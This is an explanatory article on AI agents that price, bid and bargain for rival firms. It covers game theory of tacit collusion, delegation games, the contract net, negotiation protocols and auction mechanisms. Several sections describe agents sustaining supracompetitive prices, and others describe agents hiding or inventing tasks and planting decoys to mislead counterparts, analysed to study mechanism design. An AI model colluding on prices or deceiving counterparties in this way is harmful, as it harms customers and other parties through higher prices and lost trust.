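# AI Agents Acting for Self-Interested Firms and People: Collusion, Conflict and Manipulation

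## What it means for an AI agent to represent a self-interested party

An AI agent represents a self-interested party when it sets prices, bids, buys or bargains for one firm or person and deals with others whose interests differ. For example, two shops in the same town, North and South, both sell coffee machines. Every morning a program at North reads South's price, its own stock and yesterday's sales, and posts a new price. A program at South does the same. Neither owner checks the price before customers see it.

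In the graduate textbook *Multiagent Systems*, Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009) declined to give a precise definition of an agent because the field had never agreed on one. They loosely defined a multi-agent system as several autonomous entities with different information, different interests, or both. The shops fit on both counts, since North's program has no access to South's stock records and the two owners want the same customers. For agents built on language models, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) apply a more concrete test in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. An agent runs a loop in which it plans a step, acts using its tools, observes the result and starts again. They acknowledge that chess engines and rule-based automation also run such loops, so a pricing program that cannot process language still qualifies.

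An agent's *principal* is the firm or person it acts for, and an agent that decides or bargains for a principal is that principal's *representative*. A *self-interested agent*, which need not be malicious, pursues its own or its principal's payoff rather than a goal shared by the whole system.

### Two gaps in incentives

North's owner wants profit, but suppose the supplier tuned North's program to maximise revenue, which is easier to measure. The program will then cut prices too far and sell many coffee machines at a margin the owner would not have accepted. This is a gap between the goals of a principal and those of its own representative. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare it to an incomplete contract, since neither an employment contract nor a designer's reward can cover every contingency. A powerful optimiser may therefore be optimising the wrong thing. They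 add that such errors can also affect the wider market. Small, independent mistakes by shopping agents cancel out in a large market, but if the agents all favour the same marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want.

If the fault were repaired, both programs would maximise exactly their owners' profit, without error. The owners' interests would still conflict, however loyal the programs were, because a customer who buys at North does not buy at South.

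*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a mathematical model of agents acting for principals. The model has two games with the same moves, one scored by the agents' payoffs and the other by the principals'. *Control* fails when an agent does not act as its principal would like. *Cooperation* fails when the agents work badly together, even if each serves its principal well. Either failure can come from conflicting preferences or from incompetence.

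In Sourbut and colleagues' running example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. If the passengers share these values, the motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does (3 against 2 if the other car is there, 6 against 0 if it is not). Two perfectly loyal cars therefore both take the motorway and get 3 each, whereas they would have averaged 4 by splitting up. This loss is mild, but Sourbut and colleagues also proved that there are games with faultless agents and a single equilibrium in which the principals lose nearly all the welfare at stake.

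### The shops' pricing game

For the two shops, let each program choose between a high and a low price for one period. The profits, with North's written first, are these:

| | South prices high | South prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **North prices high** | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| **North prices low** | 15, 2 | 6, 6 |

If South prices high, North earns 15 by undercutting and 10 by matching. If South prices low, North earns 6 by also pricing low and 2 by pricing high. North therefore earns more by pricing low in both cases, and the same holds for South. This makes both shops pricing low the only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. Each owner earns 6 instead of the 10 they would each earn if both priced high, because each program acts only in its own owner's interest.

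The owners would have earned more if their programs had been disloyal. The shops' joint profit is 20 if both price high, 17 if one undercuts and 12 if both price low. If each program maximised that joint profit, both would price high and each owner would earn 10. An owner may even deliberately give a representative a goal other than the owner's own in order to change how rivals behave, which economists call *strategic delegation*. The owners' extra profit would come from customers, who would pay higher prices. Sourbut and colleagues would still count the change as a gain, because they measure welfare as the average payoff of the principals, and customers are not players in the game. Their result that good control and good cooperation together produce good outcomes therefore holds only for the principals.

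The shops compete on price, which is called *Bertrand competition*. In *Cournot competition*, firms choose quantities instead, and the market price depends on the total. Suppose two firms make identical goods at a cost of 30 apiece, and the market price is 120 minus the number of units sold. A monopolist would charge 75. Two Cournot rivals would make 30 units each, which puts the price at 60. Two Bertrand rivals would undercut each other down to 30. North and South keep a profit of 6 at the low price because some customers prefer the nearer shop. A *supracompetitive price* is one above the one-period Nash equilibrium price, so in this example a price of 60 is supracompetitive under Bertrand competition but not under Cournot competition. Anyone who accuses pricing software of overcharging therefore has to say first what the competitive price would have been.

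### Why high prices can last

Shops do not meet once. When the game repeats, today's price can depend on what the rival did yesterday, and undercutting acquires a cost.

Let both programs follow what Shoham and Leyton-Brown call a trigger strategy: price high to begin with, and if the other shop ever prices low, price low for ever after. How much each shop cares about later profit is its *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much it values the next period's payoff against this period's. The textbook gives a second reading, on which δ is the probability that there will be a next period at all. A shop that keeps its price high earns

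10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10 / (1 − δ).

A shop that undercuts takes 15 once and 6 in every period after that:

15 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 15 + 6δ / (1 − δ).

High prices last if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, and so

δ ≥ (15 − 10) / (15 − 6) = 5/9, or about 0.56.

The numerator is what a shop gains on the day it cheats, and the denominator is that gain plus the 4 it loses on each later day. The threat is also credible, because once both shops price low, neither can earn more by raising its price alone.

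Sustaining collusion takes more patience when the punishment is milder. Under tit-for-tat, where each program copies the rival's last move, a shop could undercut, earn 2 for one period and then return to cooperation. Deterring that requires 15 + 2δ ≤ 10 + 10δ, or δ of at least 0.625. Slow detection also raises the required δ. If a price cut goes unnoticed for one extra period, the undercutter earns 15 twice, and the trigger strategy works only if δ is at least about 0.75.

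Real firms easily meet these thresholds. A shop that values next year's profit at 95 per cent of this year's would meet them even if it changed its price only once a year. So impatience seldom keeps prices down. The harder conditions are that each seller can see what the others charge, that it can tell a rival's price cut from a week of weak demand, and that all of them settle on the high price in the first place. Software clearly helps sellers see and respond to each other's prices, because a program can read a posted price within minutes and retaliate without fail. It is much less clear whether software helps them settle on the high price.

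Theory does not decide that last point. Under the *folk theorem* of repeated games, as Shoham and Leyton-Brown state it for average payoffs, any feasible division of payoffs can be an equilibrium outcome if each player gets at least what the others could hold it down to. For the shops, that minimum is 6. Pricing high for ever, pricing low for ever and taking turns to undercut, which averages 8.5 each, all meet it. The theorem can therefore be used to work out which prices can last, but not which of them two programs will find.

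In theory, two shops can't keep prices high if they know which day will be their last in competition. On that day they have no future profits to protect, so both price low. That leaves nothing to protect on the day before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. Shoham and Leyton-Brown are wary of this argument. People who play such games in experiments cooperate a good deal, especially early on, and simple programs may cooperate for a different reason. A program must count the rounds to reason back from the last one, and a program with too few internal states can't do so. In the game they analyse, limiting the size of the programs means that constant undercutting is no longer an equilibrium, while tit-for-tat is. Simple software may therefore keep prices high where a more sophisticated program would undercut.

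### Collusion with and without a message

If the two owners telephone each other and agree on the high price, they are engaging in *explicit collusion*, in which rivals communicate and agree to limit competition. If each program keeps its price high only because it has observed the other and predicts that the other will respond to any price cut, that is *tacit collusion*, which involves no agreement or messages. The trigger strategy works without communication. Economists measure the extent of either kind of collusion by the *profit gain*, which is the sellers' profit above the competitive level as a share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. Shops that took turns undercutting each other would have a profit gain of (8.5 − 6) / (10 − 6), or 0.625.

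In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a Cooperative AI Foundation report, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) doubt that the distinction between explicit and tacit collusion will hold for AI agents. Two programs may behave alike because they exchanged signals that no person would recognise as a message. They may also do so because of a common cause, such as a shared origin, without communicating.

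The designer of an auction, market or negotiation chooses its *mechanism*, the set of rules that turns the parties' messages into an outcome. Suppose an online marketplace auctions the top place on its search page, which is worth 8 to North and 5 to South. If the winner pays its own bid, North does best to bid a little over 5 and conceal that the place is worth 8 to it. If the winner pays the loser's bid, North's bid determines only whether it wins, not what it pays, so North can do no better than to bid 8. The second auction is *incentive-compatible*, meaning that each party does best by reporting the truth.

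*Strategic manipulation* means gaining an advantage through false reports, false identities or messages designed to mislead another party's agent. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe a buyer who wants the cheapest route through a transport network. Each shipper alone knows the cost of its own link, so it can overstate it. Good rules remove some of these incentives, but rules that prevent one party from gaining by lying may still fail when two cooperate. In the auction where the winner pays the loser's bid, North cannot gain by lying on its own, but if South agrees to bid nothing, North gets the top place free and the two can share the saving.

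### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by whether the agents share a goal and whether their cooperation is desirable.

*Miscoordination* is failure among agents that have the same goal. If one company bought both shops and wanted exactly one of them open on Sundays, programs that could not communicate might open both or neither. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this kind of failure by training one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on American driving rules and another on Indian rules. Cars pull over to the right for an ambulance under the American rules and to the left under the Indian ones. The mismatched pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The experiment shows how much damage incompatible habits can do, but because the experimenters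 created the mismatch, it does not measure how often such habits will arise.

In their usage, *conflict* means any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be better for one of them without being worse for another. Examples include wars, lawsuits, an overfished lake and, if only the owners' interests count, the two shops at 6 each.

*Collusion* is cooperation that harms someone outside the group. When North and South both charge the high price, they fully resolve the conflict between them at their customers' expense. Whether that outcome is a success depends on whose interests the observer counts, which game theory does not determine. Making agents more cooperative therefore does not necessarily make them safer.

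Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion, which arise from the agents' goals and which greater ability may make worse. This seems right, and the pricing game supports it, since a more capable program is better both at undercutting and at sustaining a high price. They do not treat manipulation as a separate failure, and instead list deception and the weaknesses of individual agents among the conditions that can lead to these three failures. But when an agent is talked into a bad deal, the harm to its principal is direct enough for manipulation to count as a failure by itself.

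### Where firms let agents act for them in 2026

Pricing is the most established use of such agents. Hadfield and Koh observe that algorithms already drive pricing on digital platforms. Reid and colleagues interviewed people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that companies were mostly cautious about other uses as of mid-2026. Companies used agents freely for internal work such as coding and research, but gave external-facing agents narrow jobs, like extracting data from submitted documents or answering customers from a fixed handbook. They rarely connected their agents to other agents on purpose. Consumers, who don't need a compliance department's approval, had gone further, and their general-purpose agents had begun using companies' customer services.

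Firms seem to be moving fastest in purchasing. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press report from July, agents were already negotiating supplier contracts and closing deals, while companies were still working out how much authority to give them. In November, according to Shao's *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (2026), Amazon's marketplace for business software began letting companies give an agent a budget and a set of rules and let it choose the product.

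In an October interview, summarised in Chinese by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, described how an agent's authority to negotiate grows. Keil said large companies used not to haggle over purchases below about $50,000 because they had nobody to spare, so even a mediocre negotiating agent was an improvement. No client trusted the agent at first, so a person approved each move it proposed. As trust grew, clients raised the limit on what it could negotiate alone from thousands of dollars to tens and then hundreds of thousands. Engineers stayed involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions. Keil sells these agents and so has good reason to describe the process as smooth, but a firm would also give a new human buyer a low limit and raise it with experience.

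## Distributed AI from the contract net to bargaining between rival owners, 1980 to 1996

The first programs that negotiated with one another came from *distributed AI*, a branch of research that took shape around 1980 and dealt with problems too large or too spread out for one computer. These programs did not have rival owners. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) defined its subject as the cooperative solution of problems by a decentralised, loosely connected collection of problem solvers. Over the next fifteen years, some researchers continued to study negotiation but stopped assuming that the programs would cooperate.

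### Why researchers split problems among programs

Tracking vehicles by sound is a typical problem of this kind. Microphones scattered over a wide area pick up engine noise, which computers use to map the vehicles' movements as they happen. *The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* (Lesser and Corkill, 1983) describes a simulator for experiments on a simplified version of this task. Each sensor has a short range and makes large errors, so a computer that relies on one sensor may miss a real vehicle or report one that does not exist. Comparing data from several sensors would correct many of these errors, but sending all the raw data across the network would take far too much communication.

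In Lesser and Corkill's solution, each computer forms a tentative picture from its own sensors and sends its neighbours only its conclusions, such as a vehicle's type, speed and rough position. The neighbours use these to interpret their own noisy data, and the pictures gradually converge. The evidence that this could work came from a pilot experiment in which three copies of Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program, each received one stretch of a recording and exchanged only their guesses at phrases. The network performed well, and its performance declined only gradually when as many as half the messages were lost.

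In the pilot, a computer with very noisy data often reached a wrong answer quickly and sent it to the others, which then wasted time on it. Lesser and Corkill rightly treated this as a coordination problem, since all three programs were working on the same recording for the same people. But a program owned by a rival could cause the same delay on purpose.

### The contract net

In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) gave four reasons for dividing a problem among many computers: speed, reliability, the ease of adding new machines, and a natural fit with problems that are already spread out in space. Sending every job through a central dispatcher would undo much of this, so Smith's protocol assigns each job roughly the way a business puts work out to tender. One computer, or *node*, acts as the manager of a job and another as its contractor. Any node can take either role, and a contractor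 can divide its job and become the manager of the parts.

In Smith's simulated example, node 25 has plenty of processing power but no sensors, and it needs sound signals from its area. It broadcasts an *announcement* that gives its position and a deadline. The announcement limits bidding to nodes in area A that have a sensor, and requests each bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors.

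Node 42 qualifies. It has also heard from other managers, and it ranks them by distance because nearby nodes are easier to communicate with. Just before the nearest manager's deadline, it sends a *bid* that gives its position and lists its sensors, two of type S and one of type T. Node 25 looks for a set of bidders that covers the area with a suitable mix of sensors, and sends node 42 an *award* naming the two S sensors to use. Node 42 does the work and returns the results in a *report*, in instalments or all at once. If node 25 no longer needs the work, it can cancel the contract with a termination message.

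Both nodes choose by their own criteria, node 25 for a good spread of sensors and node 42 for a nearby manager. But their interests never conflict, because one designer programmed both to help build the same map. Smith therefore needed neither prices nor a way to check that bids were true.

Suppose node 42 belonged to a separate firm that was paid for each job. The firm could win more work by listing sensors it did not have. If node 25 chose the cheapest bidder, the firm would gain by quoting as far above its real cost as it thought its competitors would allow. Bids in the contract net are binding, but only because every node is programmed to honour them. A firm that won node 25's job and then received a better offer would profit by dropping the first job, and the protocol has no penalty for that.

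Sandholm and Lesser (2001) pointed out in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* that managers in Smith's contract net could cancel a half-finished job only because the contractors were not self-interested. A self-interested contractor would want payment for the work already done.

### Bids at marginal cost

Smith had left open how a node should decide what to bid. Sandholm (1993) supplied a rule based on *marginal cost*, the amount that one more job adds to an agent's total cost. TRACONET, a system that used this rule, let five dispatch centres around Finland trade deliveries. One company owned three of the centres and another owned two.

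Suppose one centre would save 100 by not making a delivery. It announces the delivery with a maximum price of 100. A second centre already has a truck going that way and could add the delivery for 60, so it bids 60. The first centre awards the job to the lowest bidder if the bid is below what it would save. In Sandholm's experiment the price was halfway between the announced maximum and the bid, so here the first centre would pay 80 and each centre would gain 20. Such trades can lower the total cost of transport even if the centres don't share a goal or use the same route-planning software.

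Sandholm tested this on a week of real vehicle and delivery data and reported considerable savings. However, the centres in the test calculated their bids honestly, and under the pricing rule they could earn more by overstating their costs. A centre with a cost of 60 that bid 90 would receive 95 and gain 35 instead of 20, as long as nobody else bid less. Sandholm remarked that paying the winner its own bid would be closer to how competing firms make contracts, but that rule also rewards a bidder for overstating its cost. The experiment therefore shows how much two companies could save by trading jobs at their true costs, but not whether they would reveal those costs.

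Even an honest agent may find its marginal cost hard to work out. If two deliveries go to neighbouring addresses, giving one away saves almost nothing because the truck still has to make the trip, but giving both away saves the whole trip. TRACONET could therefore offer several deliveries as one item. Marginal cost was also hard to work out because a centre often had several bids outstanding and did not know which it would win. When Sandholm allowed many bids at once, costs fell in fewer rounds of negotiation, but centres sometimes had to accept jobs that had become unprofitable since they bid.

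### Contracts with a price for leaving

Sandholm and Lesser (1996), in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, proposed letting either side leave a contract by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. Neither side has to prove why it is leaving. An ordinary binding contract is the special case in which the penalties are too high for anyone to pay. If a contract instead lists every event that would change its terms, the list soon becomes unmanageable, and a party that alone can observe an event may lie about it.

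In their 2001 article, they worked through a case with a customer who needs a job done and a contractor who can do it. Each will later receive one outside offer. The customer's is equally likely to be any price from 0 to 100, and the contractor's any price from 0 to 110. Without a contract, the customer expects to pay 50 and the contractor expects to earn 55. No binding price suits both, because the customer would refuse to pay more than 50 and the contractor would refuse to take less than 55.

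Now suppose the contract price is 52.5, with a penalty of 30 if the customer leaves and 20 if the contractor does. The contractor must announce its decision first. If the contractor stays, the customer leaves only when its outside offer is below 22.5, since it must also pay the penalty of 30. This happens 22.5 per cent of the time. A simple contractor would leave for any offer above 72.5, the contract price plus its penalty. A strategic one leaves only for an offer above 87, because if it stays, the customer may leave anyway, and the contractor would then collect 30 and still have its outside offer.

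When both sides behave in this calculating way, the customer's expected cost falls from 50 to about 45.8, and the contractor's expected income rises from 55 to about 61.7. Both gain because each can take an unusually good outside offer and compensate the other for leaving. The contractor still passes up some good offers because it is reluctant to leave, but this does not cancel the gain. Sandholm and Lesser assumed that each side knows how likely the other's possible offers are, which two firms new to each other may not know. The arrangement also requires someone to make the side that leaves pay the compensation.

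### Agents with different goals

Sandholm added self-interest to a protocol built for cooperation, but others had started from self-interest some years earlier. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) studied agents with different goals that could exchange offers and make binding deals. They showed that communication let such agents coordinate some mutually beneficial arrangements that they otherwise could not. Rosenschein writes, on a Hebrew University page about the group's early research, that this work extended distributed AI to self-interested agents and coined the term "benevolent agents" for the components of earlier systems, which were assumed to share a common interest.

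If each agent has its own designer, nobody can program all of them to behave well. In *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) concluded that only the rules of negotiation were left to design. They imagined makers of electronic diaries agreeing in advance on the rules their products would use to arrange meetings with one another. Good rules would be efficient, meaning that no agent could do better without another doing worse. They would also be stable, so that no maker could gain by secretly building a more devious diary. In a companion article, *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, they argued that game theory fits computers better than people, because a program actually fixes its strategy before the game begins.

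Which rules work depends on the setting, and they sorted settings into three nested classes. In a *task-oriented domain*, each agent has a list of jobs, and agents can only help each other, by redistributing the jobs. In a *state-oriented domain*, actions have side effects that can hinder or help others. If a husband takes the family car to work, his wife cannot take it to hers, but if she drives it to a baseball game, she also empties the garage where he wants to do carpentry. In a *worth-oriented domain*, agents can also rank outcomes that only partly meet their goals, which makes compromise easier. Agents can have reason to lie even in a task-oriented domain, where they conflict least.

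### Hiding a letter and inventing one

Two delivery agents, Red and Blue, meet at a post office in the morning. Each has a sack of letters to deliver before returning and wants to travel as short a distance as possible. They may exchange letters before they set out. Neither can see into the other's sack, so each announces what it has. They then choose the division of the letters that gives the largest product of the distances each agent saves, and toss a coin if there is a tie. This rule comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining.

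The road is a loop of eight miles. A bakery stands one mile from the post office in one direction, a mill stands three miles from it in the other, and a farm stands opposite the post office, four miles away in either direction. Red has letters for the bakery and the mill, and Blue has one for the farm. Working alone, each would have to travel eight miles. One trip round the loop would deliver everything, so if both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who makes it. Each expects to travel four miles.

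Now Red hides the bakery letter and claims to have only the mill letter, which would take six miles to deliver alone. A deal cannot require Red to go all the way round, because that takes eight miles, more than the six Red claims it would travel alone. The only efficient deal left is for Blue to deliver both declared letters. Blue would travel eight miles alone anyway, so it has no reason to refuse. Red then secretly delivers the bakery letter, a round trip of two miles.

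An agent can also gain by inventing a letter. Suppose instead that two roads leave the post office, one to a house two miles away and the other to a shop one mile away, and that Red and Blue each have letters for both places. If they are honest, they toss a coin for the shorter trip, and each expects to travel three miles. But if Red claims to have another letter for a cottage three miles beyond the shop, Blue will not take that road, because the trip to the cottage and back is eight miles and Blue could deliver all its own letters alone in six. Red therefore gets the shop road and travels only two miles, to the shop and back.

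Both lies work because a handful of letters can be divided in only a few ways, and Red can rule out the ones it dislikes. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proposed the *all-or-nothing deal* as a remedy, in which a weighted coin toss decides which agent delivers all the letters. The weight can take any value, so the rule can divide the declared saving equally between the two agents.

In the first case Red and Blue declare trips of six and eight miles. The combined trip is eight miles, which saves six, and each agent is entitled to half the saving. Red's share of the work is therefore three miles out of eight, so it has a 3/8 chance of having to make the whole trip. If Red is chosen, it travels eight miles and passes the bakery on the way. If Blue is chosen, Red still has to travel two miles to deliver the hidden letter. Red therefore travels 4.25 miles on average, slightly more than the four it would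 have expected if honest. Inventing a letter leaves Red worse off than hiding one, because an agent that claims more work receives a larger share of it. Red now has a 3/4 chance of having to deliver everything, and if Blue is chosen instead, Blue will ask for a letter that does not exist.

| Red's expected distance in miles | Dividing the letters | All-or-nothing deal |
|---|---|---|
| **Loop road, honest** | 4 | 4 |
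| **Loop road, hides the bakery letter** | 2 | 4.25 |
| **Two roads, honest** | 3 | 3 |
| **Two roads, invents the cottage letter** | 2 | 4.5 |

### Where lies pay

Whether lying can ever help an agent under the weighted coin depends on how the work adds up when jobs are combined. A domain is *subadditive* if doing two sets of jobs together never takes more work than doing them separately. The post office example is subadditive because both agents must return to the start. If they could finish anywhere, and two addresses were each one mile from the start in opposite directions, two agents would travel two miles in total but one agent would travel three, so combining the jobs would add a mile.

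A domain is *concave* if, in addition, adding a job to a list never adds more work than adding it to a shorter list contained in the first. Sending faxes is concave if the only work counted is one connection to each destination, and so is delivering letters on roads that branch but never form loops. Zlotkin and Rosenschein concluded that no lie can benefit an agent in a concave domain under all-or-nothing deals. In subadditive domains that are not concave, they found that an agent can often gain from a *decoy*, a false job that it can make real if challenged, and that it may not need to know all of the other agent's jobs to do this.

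A different map shows how a decoy works. Three separate roads, each four miles long, run from the post office to a farm. Red has a letter for the farm, an eight-mile round trip. Blue has letters for two houses, one mile along the first road and one mile along the second, and must travel four miles to deliver both and return. One agent could deliver everything in eight miles by going out on the first road and back on the second. If both are honest, together they save four miles, and Red expects to travel six.

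Red now writes a decoy letter to someone halfway along the third road. The letter adds nothing to the trip Red would make alone, since Red could go out that way, but it adds two miles to the combined trip. The joint saving appears to shrink to two miles, and Red's chance of having to deliver everything falls from 75 to 70 per cent. If Red has to go, it throws the decoy away and travels eight miles, so its average distance falls to 5.6 miles. If Blue has to go, the letter is there to carry, so Blue cannot discover the trick.

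The result for concave domains also seems to require that the liar always has to make a separate trip for a hidden job. Suppose Red has faxes for seven cities and Blue has faxes for two of the same seven, with each connection costing 1. If both are honest, Red expects to pay 6. If Red hides one of the two shared cities, it has an 11/14 chance of having to send everything, in which case it must call the hidden city for Blue anyway. Red then expects to pay about 5.7. Hiding a job failed on the loop road partly because Red usually won the toss and had to make the extra trip. An agent with much more work than its partner usually loses the toss and has to do all the jobs, so it rarely needs a separate trip for the hidden one.

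### Why truth is the best bid in Vickrey's auction

In these delivery problems, whether an agent can gain by lying depends on the map, but in the auction for the top place on the search page, no bidder could gain by lying because the winner paid the loser's bid. The economist William Vickrey described that rule in 1961. When bidders compete for a job, the rule is reversed, so the lowest bidder wins and receives the *second-lowest* bid.

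Suppose three hauliers bid for a delivery that would cost them 18, 20 and 23 respectively. If the winner were paid its own bid, the first haulier might bid 21, guessing that nobody would go below 22. The second haulier could then win with a bid of 20, despite its higher costs. Each haulier would also have a reason to spend money on studying its rivals.

Under Vickrey's rule, none of the three hauliers can gain by bidding anything other than its cost. The first haulier wins with a bid of 18 and receives 20. If it bid 19, it would still receive 20, and if it bid 21, it would lose the job and its profit of 2. Bidding 15 would make no difference here, but if a rival had bid 16, the first haulier would win the job at 16 and lose 2 on it. The second haulier could win only by bidding below 18, and would then receive 18 for work that costs it 20.

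The customer pays 20 for work that costs the winner 18. The extra 2 is what the customer pays to get truthful bids, and it shrinks when many hauliers have similar costs. The rule still fails if bidders agree on their bids, as North and South could, and a haulier who enters under false identities can sometimes raise the price.

### The limit for two parties

Vickrey's rule relies on somebody outside the competition to pay the premium. When one buyer bargains with one seller, there is no such person, and in 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no rule can do everything one would want. Their theorem concerns a single item. The seller alone knows what the item costs it to give up, and the buyer alone knows what it is worth to have. The two values are independent, each may lie anywhere in a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so neither party can be sure beforehand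 that a sale makes sense. Both care only about their expected gain in money. Under these conditions no mechanism has all four of these properties:

- It is efficient, so the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller.
- It is incentive-compatible, so each party does best to report its true value if the other does.
- It is voluntary, so neither party, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part.
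- It needs no subsidy from outside.

Giving up the last property makes the other three easy to obtain. The two parties trade whenever the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's reported cost, with the buyer paying that cost and the seller receiving that value. As in Vickrey's auction, neither party's report affects its own price, so both tell the truth. But if the cost is 40 and the value is 60, the buyer pays 40, the seller receives 60, and a third party has to supply the other 20. When the cost and the value are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 100, the subsidy averages about 16.7, which equals the average gain from trade. No efficient, truthful and voluntary mechanism requires a smaller average subsidy.

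Without a subsidy, some trades that would benefit both sides fail. Sandholm's TRACONET set the price halfway between the two sides' figures. If both sides choose their figures strategically and at the same time, then in the standard equilibrium for values between 0 and 100, a seller with a cost of 40 asks for about 51.7 and a buyer with a value of 60 offers about 48.3. They do not trade, although a sale would have created a gain of 20. Buyers and sellers trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25, and they obtain about 84 per cent of the possible gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that for these ranges no unsubsidised, voluntary mechanism does better on average.

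The rest is lost because each side has private information and an interest in misreporting it. A more capable negotiating agent cannot recover it, since the agents in this example already make no mistakes and serve their principals perfectly.

Under the theorem, all four conditions can still be met in some cases. If both parties know that the cost is below 40 and the value above 60, a fixed price of 50 meets them. The parties can also meet them by committing themselves before either learns its own value, because the third condition then has to hold only on average. Red and Blue are an example of the first case. In a subadditive domain, combining the letters never lengthens the total journey, so the agents always know that a deal is worth making and can disagree only about how to share the saving.

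## Why a firm may give its agent a goal other than profit

A principal can sometimes do better with a representative that does not share its goal, because the other side responds to what it expects that representative to do. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000. A seller who knows this can hold out for nearly the full amount. But suppose the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and "not a cent more", and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this too, holding out is pointless, and the agent gets the house for $16,000 because it has no power to offer more.

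The seller can use the same tactic. If the seller has already made a binding promise to take no less than $19,000, the sale falls through, even though a price of $17,000 would have suited both sides. Hadfield and Koh see a risk that AI agents will make such failures more common. A firm that wants a stubborn negotiator has to find one among the people it can hire, but in theory it can give a program any preferences it likes. If every owner makes its agent stubborn, much of the gain from trade may be lost.

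### Two owners who reward sales

In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Fershtman and Judd applied this idea to firms that compete on quantity. John Vickers had published a similar model in 1985. In Fershtman and Judd's model, two owners who care only about profit each set a goal for their manager. The managers learn both goals and then choose how much to produce.

Let the market price be a − Q, where Q is total output, and let each unit cost c to make, with a − c = 60. If both managers maximise profit, the first chooses output q₁ to maximise (60 − q₁ − q₂)q₁, where q₂ is the rival's output. This gives q₁ = (60 − q₂)/2, and the same rule holds for the rival. Each firm therefore makes 20 units, the price is 20 above cost, and each owner earns 400.

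Now let the owners reward sales revenue as well as profit. A manager with this goal gives less weight to costs, and so behaves as if each unit were cheaper to make than it is. Call the difference s. If the true cost is 30, for example, a goal with 60 per cent weight on profit and 40 per cent on revenue makes the manager act as if the cost were 18, so s is 12. The first manager's best choice becomes (60 + s₁ − q₂)/2, and solving for both managers together gives

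q₁ = (60 + 2s₁ − s₂)/3, and a price above cost of (60 − s₁ − s₂)/3.

Increasing s₁ by 3 raises the first firm's output by 2 units and lowers its rival's by 1. The first owner's profit is the product of the two expressions, and it is largest when s₁ = (60 − s₂)/4.

If the rival's manager still maximises profit, the first owner does best by setting s₁ at 15. The first firm then makes 30 units and the rival 15, the price is 15 above cost, and the first owner earns 450 while the rival's owner earns 225. But if both owners choose s this way, each ends up setting it at 12. Each firm then makes 24 units, the price is only 12 above cost, and each owner earns 288.

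If each owner has to choose between a plain profit goal and the goal with s = 12, the profits are these, with the first owner's written first:

| | Rival's goal is profit | Rival's goal includes sales |
|---|---|---|
| **First owner's goal is profit** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **First owner's goal includes sales** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

The owners' choice of what to reward has the same structure as the coffee shops' pricing game. Each owner does better by rewarding sales, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. The price falls by 8, so customers gain 352, measured by how much more they would have been willing to pay than the price, while the owners together lose 224. Fershtman and Judd showed that the distortion fades as the number of firms grows.

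An owner could instead order the manager to make 20 units, so that the rival could not exploit the manager's reactions. Fershtman and Judd argue that owners set goals rather than quantities because they don't yet know demand or costs and want a manager who can respond to them. The same is true of most firms that buy a pricing agent.

### Softer agents when firms compete on price

When firms compete on price, their owners want the opposite kind of agent. Suppose two shops sell similar but not identical goods, and a shop with markup m₁ over cost sells 33 − 2m₁ + m₂ units, where m₂ is its rival's markup. An agent that maximises profit sets m₁ = (33 + m₂)/4. If both agents do this, each chooses a markup of 11, sells 22 units and earns 242.

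Now each owner tells its agent to treat every unit as costing 1.5 more than it does. Each agent's best markup rises to (36 + m₂)/4, and both settle on 12. They sell 21 units each and earn 252. An owner who gives this instruction alone still gains a little, earning about 243, while the rival earns about 251. A shop normally raises its price when its rival does, so an owner who competes on price wants to look mild. When firms compete on quantity, an owner wants to look aggressive, because the rival makes fewer units if it expects the firm to make more.

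Buyers pay higher prices because the agents compete mildly. A single owner of both shops would choose a markup of 16.5 and earn 272.25 from each, so the instructions achieve a profit gain of about 0.33. They do so in a single period without any threat of later punishment, so the sellers don't need to be patient. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, also found that behaviour is closer to perfect competition when firms choose quantities and closer to collusion when they choose prices. Fershtman and Judd remarked that paying a manager to raise a competitor's profit might be illegal because it obviously aids collusion, whereas an instruction about a firm's own costs looks much more innocent.

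Chopin, in *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, tested the theory's predictions about human executives' pay and failed to confirm them. Brady (2025), in *Sales or Profits*, argues that a goal mixing sales and profit in fixed proportions is acceptable in theory but hard to put into practice. That objection is weaker for software, because a programmer can write the exact weights into a pricing agent's reward.

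### When rivals cannot see or trust the instructions

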